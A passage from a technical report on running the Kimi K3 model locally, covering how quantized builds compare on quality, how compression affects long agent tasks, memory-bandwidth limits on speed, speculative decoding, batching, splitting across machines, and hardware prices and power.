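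File size is a poor guide to quality. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 54.6 for another publisher's 619-gigabyte build of K3, which is larger than Unsloth's own smallest build. At that perplexity, the model gives the correct token an average probability of under 2 percent and is useless. The same publisher's 725-gigabyte build was worse, at 96. Unsloth blames poor calibration and a lack of per-layer choices. Unsloth has an interest in this comparison, but its figures for its own builds are roughly supported by measurements from AtomicChat, which also distributes compressed models on Hugging Face. AtomicChat measured 78.7 percent agreement for its own 590-gigabyte build of K3 and 87.2 percent for its 769-gigabyte build. It warns that the figures aren't exactly comparable across publishers, who use different test texts. AtomicChat's 1,197-gigabyte build reached only 87.7 percent. AtomicChat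 used that build to gather its calibration data, so it presumably made the build without any.

### The 330-gigabyte build

The smallest K3 file comes from a Hugging Face user called vcruz305. The uploader's own tests, on the build's Hugging Face page, gave these results:

| Test | 330 GB build | Full K3 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 95% | 95% |
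| AIME (competition mathematics) | 92.5% | 96% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 79.5% | 85% |

These scores are surprisingly good for 0.95 bits per parameter. The file is labeled IQ1_S, a format that uses 1.5625 bits per weight, but at that rate K3's routed experts alone would take 532 gigabytes. The uploader says all 82,432 of them are present, so the build must store them another way, perhaps with part of each expert missing. The uploader promised to release the method but had not done so on that page.

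The uploader's agreement figure of 73.7 percent is also surprising. In Unsloth's table of its narrower formats, agreement falls to 66 percent at 466 gigabytes. That figure is very probably for K3, because the table's first row matches Unsloth's 594-gigabyte K3 build almost exactly. Either the new method is far better than Unsloth's or the uploader used easier test text. An independent test would show which.

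The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they seem. HumanEval has 164 short problems and dates from 2021, so many models have probably seen its answers during training. A difference of 3.5 points on AIME is about one problem in a set of 30. The MMLU gap is less likely to be noise, because the full exam has thousands of questions. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so the build lost 5.5 of the 60 points that K3 earns above chance, or about 9 percent. Factual knowledge seems to degrade first. All four tests require only single, self-contained answers, so they don't measure the long unattended work that people want a frontier model for.

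### Do small errors add up?

*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that an agent makes about 150 tool calls (requests to run a command, open a file or the like) on average per coding task on the benchmark DeepSWE. Suppose that compression adds a 0.5 percent chance per call of a mistake that ruins the task. The agent would then have a 0.995¹⁵⁰, or 47 percent, chance of avoiding such a mistake over 150 calls, so it would finish about half as many tasks as before. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes, the chance that none ruins the task rises to 93 percent. Whether a compressed model is useful therefore depends on how often it recovers from mistakes, which per-token measures can't show.

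Per-token agreement rates can't be multiplied to predict how often two models will produce the same passage. Unsloth had full and compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B continue 300 prompts and checked whether they still matched after 32 tokens. A compressed version with 77 percent agreement matched about 8 percent of the time, whereas 0.77³² would predict 0.02 percent if disagreements were independent. Disagreements evidently cluster at certain points in a text, with long stretches of identical text in between. A mismatch is also not necessarily a mistake. Moonshot's recommended settings make K3 choose among likely tokens partly at random, so two runs of the full model would soon diverge as well.

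### Long reasoning

Studies of reasoning models generally find that 4-bit weights preserve accuracy and that accuracy starts to suffer with fewer bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. It found no loss of accuracy with 4-bit weights and a significant risk of loss with fewer bits.

Storing the weights in fewer bits lowers accuracy most on the hardest problems. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model compressed with two common methods. The model averaged 63.5 percent over five tests at 16 bits, 62 to 65 percent at 4 bits and 56 to 57 percent at 3 bits. The 3-bit versions lost a point or less on GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems, but fell from 45.6 to 30.0 percent on AIME, a much harder math competition. They also generated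 about a fifth more text, so a user would wait longer for an answer.

At 2 bits, models fail differently. Those in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), with 8 and 32 billion parameters, often repeated the same reasoning in a loop without ever settling on an answer. Retraining helps only partly. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) compressed three Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters to below 3 bits, which reduced their scores on five mathematics and coding tests to zero. After being retrained to imitate the originals, the models recovered well on short answers but not on long derivations.

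These models are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than K3, and large models seem to tolerate compression better. Unsloth's smallest build of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen uses 1.8 bits per parameter and agrees with the original about 72 percent of the time. Unsloth's K3 build uses slightly fewer bits per parameter and agrees 79 percent of the time. Applying the small models' losses directly to K3 would be too pessimistic, but long and difficult work probably still fails first.

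### Agents with tools

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that recovery can hide substantial damage at 4 bits. In its benchmark, a model acts as a customer service agent, talking to a simulated customer and calling tools to look up or change records. Each model attempted 114 tasks four times at each precision: 16, 8 and 4 bits. Scores barely changed. Gemma-4-31B, for example, solved 66.7 percent of the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4 percent at 4.

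Compressing the model from 16 bits to 4 raised the share of its calls that went to tools it didn't have from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The benchmark permits ten failed calls per task, so the agent could usually try again. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results allowing only two failures, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Compression introduced almost no new kinds of mistake but made the existing ones more frequent. Qwen-3.6, which rarely called missing tools, was unaffected. A prompt telling the agent to diagnose each failed call and try again eliminated the performance loss.

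Both predictions are partly right. Mistakes multiply, but agents correct them when they can try again. A failed lookup wastes a few seconds, but an agent that deletes the wrong file or messages the wrong person may not get another attempt.

Other studies of 4-bit models are consistent with these results but less detailed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that coding agents can keep the same final score while using tools differently and failing in different ways. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent on tool use but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications. Results from small experiments call for caution. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit agents on twenty tasks. With one prompt,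 the 8-bit Llama model scored 28 points higher than the 4-bit version. When Hu rescored the same logs with stricter rules about output format, the 8-bit model scored 15 points lower than the 4-bit version.

Kim's study is the most informative about lower bit widths because it uses long tasks and a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B. An existing 3-bit version of that model scored 96.9 percent on AIME, against 97.7 for the original, but solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. The AIME score alone would therefore be badly misleading, and the scores for the 330-gigabyte K3 come from the same kind of test.

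The loss was avoidable. Kim calibrated a new version on recordings of the full model working as an agent, counted only errors in tokens the model itself had written, and gave more bits to the parts where errors did the most harm. Each version attempted each of 113 tasks once.

| Bits per parameter | DeepSWE tasks solved | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 46 | 96.5% |
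| 2.0 | 33 | 86.0% |

The small advantage of the 3.0- and 2.5-bit versions over the original is noise, but the drop at 2.0 bits is real. The choice of calibration text also determines which abilities the model keeps. An earlier 2-bit version, tuned only on coding sessions, scored 77.3 percent on AIME, and adding general material raised the score to 86.0 percent.

At the same 2.5 bits, Unsloth's build of the model solved only 54 percent as many tasks as the original. Unsloth ran that test with different agent software, so the comparison with Kim is rough, but the software probably doesn't explain such a large difference. A much smaller study of tool use in Polish, *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), also found a sharp drop in performance at 2 bits. Its 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well from 8 bits down to 3.

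Unsloth advises against using 1-bit builds of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, which average below 2 bits per weight, for agents because they loop or fail to call tools. The same page reports that a 1-bit build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.8 percent on DeepSWE in November 2026, close to the 67.5 percent Unsloth lists for full K3. That build may use more bits per weight than its label suggests. The "1-bit" build of the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 92 gigabytes of memory for 284 billion parameters, or up to 2.6 bits each. If the newer build is similar, it succeeded at about the same width as Kim's, and the two results agree.

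There is little public evidence of how well the compressed versions of K3 itself handle long tasks. Unsloth and its users have mostly posted demonstrations, such as an animation of an aquarium cracking and bursting, written from a single prompt. One user ran that prompt on both the full model and the 861-gigabyte version, and another remarked that the glass disappeared in the compressed model's animation. In the same Hugging Face discussion, a commenter called figures like KL divergence an unsatisfying alternative to proper benchmarks, which seems fair.

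### Removing experts

A more drastic way to save memory is to delete experts. Each of K3's routed experts takes up about 17.5 megabytes, so deleting half of them would shrink the model to about 840 gigabytes without rounding the weights any further. The router would then send each token to the best of the remaining experts.

Deleting experts would barely reduce quality if many of them were idle, but in K3 they don't seem to be. AtomicChat's calibration run, on about 180,000 tokens of mixed text and code, reached 99.4 to 99.8 percent of the experts. AtomicChat also warns that calibrating on a narrow selection of text leaves most experts with too little data. Experts that are rarely used for one kind of text are evidently needed for another. Someone who wants K3 for a single purpose, such as programming in one language, might therefore delete many experts with little loss at that task, but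 the resulting specialist would have weak spots that are hard to predict.

Lee and colleagues kept every expert but deleted half of the weights inside each one, choosing which weights to keep while also rounding to 4 bits. Kimi-K2.5 retained 96.1 percent of its average score, compared with 82 to 91 percent under older methods of doing the same thing. The file has to record which positions remain, so deleting half the weights saves less than half the memory. The result needs roughly 2.7 bits per original weight, which makes it no smaller than a good 2.5-bit build.

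The losses were also uneven. Qwen3.5-397B kept 93.7 percent of its average score, but its score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 85.1 to 71.7. GSM8K requires working through several steps, while most of the other tests only require choosing an answer. Low-bit rounding also weakens multi-step work, so combining heavy pruning with heavy rounding is unlikely to avoid the problem.

### How much memory quantization can save

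K3's weights can shrink by only about 3 percent, from 1,560 to 1,510 gigabytes, without any real loss. Shrinking them by about 45 percent, to 861 gigabytes, is defensible for most uses. Kim's results show that a model can keep its ability on long tasks at 2.5 bits per parameter, but those results come from a much smaller model that its developer released in 16 bits, and from better calibration than Unsloth's K3 build is known to have had. Anyone who depends on K3 for long unattended work should test the build on that work first, and expect some loss.

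The 594-gigabyte build saves 62 percent and is probably good enough for conversation, short questions and small programs. Its performance on long tasks is doubtful because it uses only 1.7 bits per weight, and even Kim's careful version solved a quarter fewer tasks at 2.0 bits. K3's size may offset part of this loss. The 330-gigabyte build would save 79 percent, but it is too uncertain to serve as a minimum until someone else has tested it on longer tasks.

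Storing a model released in 16 bits at 4.25 bits per weight shrinks its weights by 73 percent with very little loss of quality. Storing it at 2.5 to 3 bits, with careful calibration, would shrink them by 81 to 84 percent. The cache for the text in progress stays the same size in either case.

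## Why a model that fits can still be too slow

A chip has room for at most a few hundred megabytes right next to its arithmetic units. To generate a token, it has to fetch all the active weights from memory, and it has to fetch them again for the next token. For a single text, reading the weights therefore sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

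Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from its memory each second, usually limits speed more than arithmetic does. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token. Eight accelerators sustaining 400 trillion operations per second each would finish these in 0.07 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes the fastest current accelerators about 2 milliseconds.

### How much K3 reads per token

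About half of K3's 104 billion active parameters are in the parts that Moonshot left at 16 bits. A common estimate of 52 gigabytes per token is much too low because it assumes 4 bits for every active parameter.

| Part of the model | Parameters used per token | Bits per parameter | Bytes read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chosen experts in each layer | 49 billion | 4.25 | 26 GB |
| Attention | 36 billion | 16 | 72 GB |
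| Shared experts | 12 billion | 16 | 24 GB |
| Everything else | 7 billion | 16 | 15 GB |
| Total | 104 billion | | 137 GB |

LMSYS divides the attention weights into 61 gigabytes for the KDA layers and 11 gigabytes for the MLA layers. A Hacker News commenter reached nearly the same total, about 140 gigabytes, by adding about 115 gigabytes that every token uses to 25 gigabytes of experts.

The experts take up 93 percent of K3's storage but only 19 percent of the data it reads per token. Storing the 16-bit parts in 8 bits would cut memory use by less than 4 percent but cut the data read per token by 40 percent. Compressing the experts is the better way to save memory, while attention is the first place to look for more speed, although errors there affect every token.

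To generate each token, the accelerators must read stored data about the text so far as well as the weights. At two bytes per number, a 142,000-token text adds about 4 gigabytes of reading per generated token, which is minor. A text of the maximum length adds 29 gigabytes, and under ordinary tensor parallelism every accelerator has to read its own full copy. That takes 3.6 milliseconds on the fastest accelerators, longer than reading the weights.

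### The ceiling in three kinds of memory

Nvidia rates the memory bandwidth of the GB300, the version of the B300 that it sells in racks of 72 linked accelerators, at 8 terabytes per second. Eight of them, each reading its own slice of a layer at the same time, can read 64 terabytes per second, which limits K3 to about 470 tokens per second. With sixteen, the limit is about 930.

Ordinary server memory is far slower. A processor with twelve channels of DDR5-6000 memory reads at most 12 × 48 = 576 gigabytes per second, which allows up to 4.2 tokens per second. One post on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face repository proposes a cheaper server with 1,536 gigabytes of recycled memory and a bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second. The post predicts 3 to 6 tokens per second but counts only the 25 gigabytes of experts read for each token. Reading all 137 gigabytes limits the server to 2.2 tokens per second.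 The predicted speed is possible only if the owner also compresses the attention layers and shared experts.

A solid-state disk is even slower. The developers of WASTE, the engine that runs K3 on laptops, measured 12.78 gigabytes per second from the internal disk of a recent MacBook Pro. Reading all the active weights from it would take almost 11 seconds per token.

### Why accelerators fall short of the ceiling

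vLLM measured 111 tokens per second on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen, which are 24 and 13 percent of the ceilings. Converting these speeds to times shows where the rest goes.

| | 8 GB300s | 16 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights | 2.1 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Measured time per token | 9.0 ms | 8.5 ms |
| Time left over | 6.9 ms | 7.4 ms |

Doubling the number of accelerators cut reading time by 1 millisecond but added half a millisecond elsewhere. About 7 milliseconds of the time per token barely depends on bandwidth, so faster memory would help a single user very little.

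The chips spend much of that time waiting for each other. Under tensor parallelism, each accelerator calculates only a partial result, and the results must be added together in an operation called an all-reduce before any accelerator can continue. K3 normally needs at least two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the experts, or about 186 per token. Seven milliseconds over 93 layers is only 75 microseconds per layer, so delays of a few microseconds matter.

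Starting each operation also takes time, and generating a token requires hundreds of small operations. LMSYS raised K3's single-user speed from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens per second by changing only the software, which cut the time per token by 13.7 milliseconds. Removing unnecessary operations and copies saved about 7 milliseconds, and faster exchanges between chips saved about 3.4. LMSYS lists the exchanges as the larger gain because it measures gains in tokens per second, and the same time saving adds more tokens per second when each token already takes less time. Bookkeeping also adds time. vLLM's developers cut the preparation of some tables for the KDA layers from 870 to 34 microseconds per step.

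Whether the accelerators' bandwidths add up also depends on the software. A guide to Unsloth's Hugging Face files gives about 20 tokens per second for K3 on B200s with the whole model in their memory. These files run in llama.cpp, a popular program for compressed models, which normally assigns a set of whole layers to each accelerator. The accelerators then work one at a time, so a single text is generated at the speed of one accelerator. With this arrangement, the uncompressed model could generate at most 58 tokens per second, however many accelerators the owner bought.

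### Keeping part of the model in slower memory

Offloading means leaving some weights in slower memory and using the faster memory for the rest. If the two kinds of reading happen one after the other, the time per token is at least:

bytes in fast memory ÷ fast bandwidth + bytes in slow memory ÷ slow bandwidth

K3 suits this well, because the weights it uses for every token take up only 114 gigabytes. Suppose a single B300 accelerator holds those weights and a server's ordinary memory holds the experts. For each token, the accelerator takes 14 milliseconds to read 111 gigabytes (it skips most of the vocabulary table and the image encoder), and the server's processor takes 45 milliseconds to read 26 gigabytes of experts. The limit is then 17 tokens per second, four times that of the server alone. The processor should do the experts' arithmetic itself, because moving the experts to the accelerator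 would take 0.2 seconds per token, based on another Hacker News commenter's figure of 128 gigabytes per second for even the newest connection between the two.

The same idea works on a laptop, using memory and a disk. WASTE's developers explain on Moonshot AI's repository that it keeps the weights that every token uses in memory, compressed to 27 gigabytes, and streams only the experts from disk. Each token requires reading 17 gigabytes, which would limit the speed to about 0.75 tokens per second if disk reading were the only delay. The measured speed is less than half of that, because disk reading takes only a little over half the time and arithmetic takes most of the rest. With an external USB disk that reads 0.94 gigabytes per second, each token takes thirteen seconds.

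Older laptops are much slower. The guide to Unsloth's files also mentions a 64-gigabyte M1 Max that streamed K3 from its disk at around 16 seconds per token. That machine can't hold the 111 gigabytes of 16-bit weights, so if it ran them uncompressed, it would have had to reread much of them for every token. Its disk could read nearly 100 gigabytes in 16 seconds at a plausible speed of 6 gigabytes per second. Commenters on Hacker News discussed another M1 Max project that fetched the experts over a network and took 60 to 70 seconds per token.

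Each added disk helps less than the last. Argonautlabs, who runs K3 from a MacBook's internal drive and three external ones, reported on Hacker News that one drive gave 57 percent of the four-drive speed, two gave 78 percent, and three gave 92 percent. Reserving 8 to 40 gigabytes of memory for recently used experts made the engine 4 to 48 percent slower, perhaps because it left too little memory for everything else. Moving the attention weights from memory to disk reduced speed by 60 percent, as expected from the table of bytes.

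Fewer active parameters make even very small devices usable. Willison reported 0.6 tokens per second on an iPhone for a Qwen model with 17 billion active parameters, nearly twice WASTE's speed for K3 on a laptop.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces several tokens per reading of the weights. A much smaller draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, the way it processes a prompt.

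In the standard method, the large model checks the guessed tokens in order. It accepts each one with probability p ÷ q, where p is the probability it gives the token and q is the probability the draft model gave it. If p is larger than q, it always accepts. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model underestimated, in proportion to the size of each underestimate. If it accepts every guess, it adds one more token of its own. Every possible output is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so the method does not reduce quality.

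For K3, the draft model guesses seven tokens at a time. vLLM reports an average of 4.73 accepted tokens per step for coding and 2.61 for creative writing. The draft model raised speed from 111 to 331 tokens per second on eight GB300s and from 118 to 370 on sixteen. LMSYS trained its own draft model and reached about 423 tokens per second.

These figures are for text that is easy to predict, because vLLM's published test command selects the "low entropy" category. At 4.73 tokens per step, 370 tokens per second works out to about 12.8 milliseconds per step. If steps take equally long for creative writing, the model would generate about 200 tokens per second, which is still much faster than 118.

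Checking guesses requires more reading in a mixture of experts, because each guessed token can need different experts. If the experts were selected at random, eight tokens would use about 120 different experts per layer, compared with 16 for one token. K3 would then read 305 gigabytes per step instead of 137. On accelerators this adds a few milliseconds at most, because fixed delays take up most of the step. A laptop that streams experts from disk would be slower, because it would read 7.5 times as much for at most about five tokens. Short drafts can still help there if neighboring tokens share experts. Argonautlabs uses a draft model and gained 8 percent by changing the number of guesses.

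With KDA, every guess changes the recurrent state, so the software must undo the changes from rejected guesses. Saving a copy of the state after each of eight tokens would take about 3.5 gigabytes per request. LMSYS saves only the inputs to each change, which takes about 0.1 gigabytes, and replays the accepted changes.

### Serving several requests at once

Batching generates the next token for several requests in the same pass, so the hardware can use each weight it fetches for every request that needs it. In a model without experts, all requests use the same weights, so eight requests need hardly more reading than one, apart from their caches.

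In K3, different requests use different experts, so requests in a small batch share few weights beyond those for attention and the shared experts. The table below assumes that experts are chosen at random and leaves out the caches.

| Requests in the batch | Different experts used per layer | Weights read per step | Weights read per token produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 305 GB | 38 GB |
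| 32 | 393 | 745 GB | 23 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 1,540 GB | 6 GB |

A model doesn't choose experts at random when it processes real text, but the evidence on how much the choices overlap between tokens is mixed. WASTE's developers cut reads by a factor of 2.35 when they processed a 16-token prompt as a group, perhaps on their smaller test model, where random choice would have saved much less. Argonautlabs' engine reads about 9 terabytes for a 512-token prompt in eight groups of 64, which means it reads more than three quarters of the experts for each group, slightly above the table's estimate.

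Small batches are still efficient on accelerators, because the requests also share the fixed delays. If those delays stay at 7 milliseconds, each step for eight requests on eight GB300s would take about 12 milliseconds. Each user would get about 85 tokens per second instead of 111, but total output would be about six times as high on the same hardware.

Speculative decoding and batching compete for the same spare capacity. LMSYS found that a chat workload keeps about 2.7 tokens per step, so most of the eight positions checked are wasted. This waste has almost no effect on speed with one user, but checking only the most promising guesses raised total output by 68 percent with 256 requests.

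A small installation usually runs out of memory for cached text before its reading speed becomes the limit. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent on one server with eight B300s. The server could cache 3.25 million tokens, and its total output stopped rising above eight simultaneous sessions. With more sessions, it kept discarding cached text that it soon needed again. It could have reused 95 percent of its input but reused less than 10 percent and had to reprocess the rest.

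Dividing the cache among the accelerators instead of duplicating it on each one raises this limit. On eight GB300s, LMSYS increased cache capacity this way from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens. Output collapsed at 16 sessions with duplicated caches but reached 541 tokens per second at 48 sessions, or about 11 per session, with a divided cache.

| Installation | Simultaneous agent sessions | Source |
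|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | no gain above 8 | Chen and colleagues |
| 8 GB300s, divided cache | 48 | LMSYS |
| 16 GB200s | 1 to 56 | vLLM |
| 16 MI355Xs, in two servers | 8 to 48 | vLLM |

vLLM's figures are the loads at which its developers tested each setup. They don't guarantee that every session runs quickly at the upper end.

### Why long prompts need arithmetic

During prefill, each reading of the weights serves thousands of prompt tokens, so reading adds very little time per token. A chunk of 8,192 tokens uses practically all of K3's experts, and eight GB300s can read the whole model in 24 milliseconds. The chunk also needs 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take half a second at the assumed 400 trillion per second for each accelerator, or about twenty times as long as reading the weights.

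This is a problem for ordinary processors and desktop machines, which fall even further behind accelerators in arithmetic than in bandwidth. It matters most for agents, which read far more than they write. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues replayed, the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the median session had 65 turns.

The website 0dev collects reports from people who run models at home. Its *First Kimi K3 Benchmark on Home Lab Achieves 4 Tokens per Second* reports that a compressed build reads prompts (prefill) at 50 to 70 tokens per second and writes at 4. At these speeds, writing the 444 tokens would take under two minutes, but reading the 142,000-token prompt would take 34 to 47 minutes. Eight accelerators would read the same prompt in about 9 seconds, not counting the time attention takes to compare tokens.

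Most of an agent's input repeats what it has already read, so saving the cache between turns avoids most of the rereading. If the home machine could reuse 95 percent of the input, it would have only about 7,000 new tokens to read, which would take roughly two minutes. A slow machine therefore needs enough memory to hold the cache as well as the model.

Adding long tool outputs to a long text also requires extra memory or computation in K3, because its MLA layers store compressed lists. Chen and colleagues describe two ways of using these lists. The software can rebuild the full keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory, or work directly on the compressed lists, which takes up to 3.4 times as many operations per token in their example, a DeepSeek model. The main serving programs rebuild the keys and values one chunk at a time.

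Streaming from disk adds its own delay. Argonautlabs' laptop processes prompts slowly mainly because it rereads most of the experts for each group of 64 tokens. The developer plans next to read each expert once per layer, which would cut the data read from disk to about a sixth. For long prompts, the laptop's computing speed would then become the limit.

### Splitting a model across machines

Several machines together can hold a model too large for any one of them. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes doing this with an 817-gigabyte build of K3. The speed depends heavily on whether the owner splits the model between layers or within them.

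If each machine holds a block of layers, it passes on its result once per token. In most models this result is a single row of numbers, which for K3 would be 7,168 numbers, or 14 kilobytes. K3's layers can also use results from earlier in the model, so a machine may have to pass on up to nine such rows, or 129 kilobytes. Even that is very little data for a network. But the machines work in turn, so four of them have four times the memory of one but process a single text no faster.

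Splitting every layer across the machines makes reading faster because they all read at the same time. They must then combine their results about 186 times per token. With two machines, each sends only 14 kilobytes per exchange, or 2.7 megabytes per token, but the calculation can't continue until each exchange finishes.

The table below gives the time the network adds to each token, assuming a one-way delay of 0.1 milliseconds for Ethernet and 20 milliseconds for an internet connection.

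| Link | Four machines, each with a block of layers | Two machines splitting every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gigabit Ethernet | 3.5 ms | 40 ms |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet | 0.7 ms | 21 ms |
| 1-gigabit internet connection | 83 ms | 3.7 seconds |

A tenfold increase in bandwidth only halves the time added by splitting every layer across machines, because almost 19 milliseconds of that time is network delay. Over the internet, nearly all of the added time is delay, so more bandwidth wouldn't help. Giving each machine a set of whole layers could work even between distant buildings, if the machines are fast enough.

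Special links reduce the delay by letting one machine write directly into another's memory. A guide on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face repository describes how to use such a link, over Thunderbolt cables, to split every layer of a large model between two Mac Studios.

During prefill, the volume of data sent between machines matters more than the delay on each transfer, because thousands of tokens share each delay. If two machines split every layer, each would send about 380 gigabytes for a 142,000-token prompt, which would take 50 minutes over 1-gigabit Ethernet. If each machine instead holds a block of layers, at most 18 gigabytes cross each link, mostly while the machines are calculating. The machines can also work on different chunks of the prompt at the same time, so extra machines do speed up prefill. Using this layout on eight GB300s, LMSYS overlapped 91 percent of the transfer time with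 calculation and processed up to 1.7 times as much prompt text as with its alternative method. The layout was slower for a single short request.

### Speed by type of memory

The maximum speeds below assume that K3 generates one text at a time using its released weights. The measured speeds for accelerators taking turns and for WASTE come from compressed versions, which require reading less data.

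| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second | Measured, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300s reading together | 128 TB/s | 930 | 118, or 370 with speculative decoding |
| 8 GB300s reading together | 64 TB/s | 470 | 111, or 331 with speculative decoding |
| Accelerators taking turns | 8 TB/s | 58 | about 20 (B200s) |
| One B300, with the experts in server memory | 8 TB/s and 576 GB/s | 17 | – |
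| Server memory alone | 576 GB/s | 4.2 | – |
| Laptop memory, with the experts on its disk | 12.8 GB/s from disk | 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.34 (WASTE) |
| Laptop disk alone | 12.8 GB/s | 0.09 | about 0.06 (older laptop, some weights probably in memory) |

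## Machines that can do it, with their price and power

The machines that run Kimi K3 range from a liquid-cooled rack costing millions of dollars to a desktop box that draws less power than a gaming PC. Speeds in the table below are for a single user. Prices are from 2026 and change quickly. A dash marks a figure without a good public source.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest K3 build it holds | Tokens per second | Price | Power |
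|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | full | 118 (measured on 16 of them) | millions of dollars | about 135 kW (rated) |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | full | 111 (measured on GB300s) | about $54 an hour | 10 kW (observed) to 12 kW |
| 8 MI355Xs | 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | full | – | – | about 14 kW (calculated) |
| 16 H200s | 2.3 TB | 77 TB/s | full | – | about $53 an hour | about 20 kW (rated) |
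| 32 H100s | 2.6 TB | 107 TB/s | full | 5.8 (measured) | $64 to $70 an hour | up to 40 kW (rated) |
| 4 B200s | 0.7 TB | 32 TB/s | 649 GB | 36 (measured, 594 GB build) | about $21 an hour | about 6 kW (calculated) |
| DGX Station | 0.75 TB | 7 and 0.4 TB/s | 711 GB, barely | at most 30 (calculated) | – | 1.6 kW (rated) |
| 16 DGX Sparks | 2 TB | 4.4 TB/s | full | 15 to 21 (measured) | about $100,000 | about 2 kW (owners' figure) |
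| 4 Mac Studios | 2 TB | 3.3 TB/s | full | 14.7 (measured, 817 GB build) | about $40,000 when new | about 1.1 kW (rated) |
| Processor-only server | 1.5 to 2 TB | 0.6 TB/s | full | at most 4.2 (calculated) | $45,000 or more | about 1 kW (calculated) |

### The 72-GPU rack

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 could hold thirteen copies of K3 or, with a tenth of its memory left free, a single model of about 35 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each. But one person gains little from so many accelerators, because K3 runs barely faster on sixteen than on eight.

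The rack is built for busy services. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks it first, at 8,047 tokens per second per accelerator when each user receives 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 for the accelerators in ordinary eight-GPU servers under the same conditions. Most of these tokens are input reused from the cache, not newly written text. A third more throughput per accelerator is valuable to a company with thousands of users, but the rack needs a building that can supply 135 kilowatts and liquid cooling.

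### One eight-GPU server

According to vLLM, the easiest way to run K3 is on a single server with eight B300s or eight MI355Xs. The same server can run K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cloud company Spheron reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) that both models have the same 1.56-terabyte download, so K3.1 Pro doesn't need a second server despite its "8-bit precision" label. On eight B300s, Spheron measured 2,073 output tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests, or about 32 per request.

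A server can generate text faster for each user if it serves fewer users at once. SemiAnalysis measured B300 servers delivering 200 tokens per second to each user, but total output per accelerator was then a third of what it was at 50 tokens per second per user.

Buying such a server probably costs half a million dollars or more. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's repository, one user estimated $1 million to $1.5 million for a standalone cluster, which would cover two or three servers. Another estimated that second-hand accelerators with enough memory would cost at least $350,000.

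Rental prices vary even more. Spheron's spot price in November 2026 was $53.92 an hour, or about $472,000 a year, which is close to the cost of buying. At a spot price, the company can take the machine back without notice. SemiAnalysis uses $2.26 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour in its cost model, or $18 to $24 an hour for the server, less than half of Spheron's price. Spheron warns against relying on one reading because it has seen the spot price of H100s double in an afternoon.

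AMD checked its setup of eight MI355X chips by running all 1,319 questions of the arithmetic test GSM8K, but published no speeds. AMD rates each chip at 1.4 kilowatts, so the eight chips alone can draw 11.2 kilowatts.

### Two or four older servers

vLLM's settings page marks the H200 as verified for K3 and gives a command that divides the model between two eight-GPU servers. At Spheron's prices, sixteen H200s rent for almost exactly as much as eight B300s, and they are a worse buy. H200s can't calculate with 4-bit numbers directly, so they convert the weights to 16 bits during each calculation. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, the GB300 rack processes 169 times as many tokens per chip as H200s do. That comparison requires 107 tokens per second for every user, which is probably near the H200s' limit, so the gap should be smaller at lower speeds. Google Cloud also uses two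 servers for K3 when it runs the model on B200s.

H100s have only 80 gigabytes each, so K3 needs 32 of them. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), by the cloud company Hyperstack, describes running it this way on four rented servers, at $64 an hour. The weights took up about 60 gigabytes on each card. Hyperstack's log shows cache space for only 140,352 tokens, so a longer text would not fit, although the company advertises the full context of a million tokens.

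Spheron cites a measurement of 5.8 tokens per second for one user, and 14 in total for four users, on 32 H100s in four Hyperstack servers. The H100s' memory bandwidth would allow several hundred tokens per second, but the servers exchanged results over ordinary Ethernet, which is far too slow for a model split within every layer. A large installation with a slow network can therefore be slower than a cluster of desktop machines.

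### Four B200s or one DGX Station

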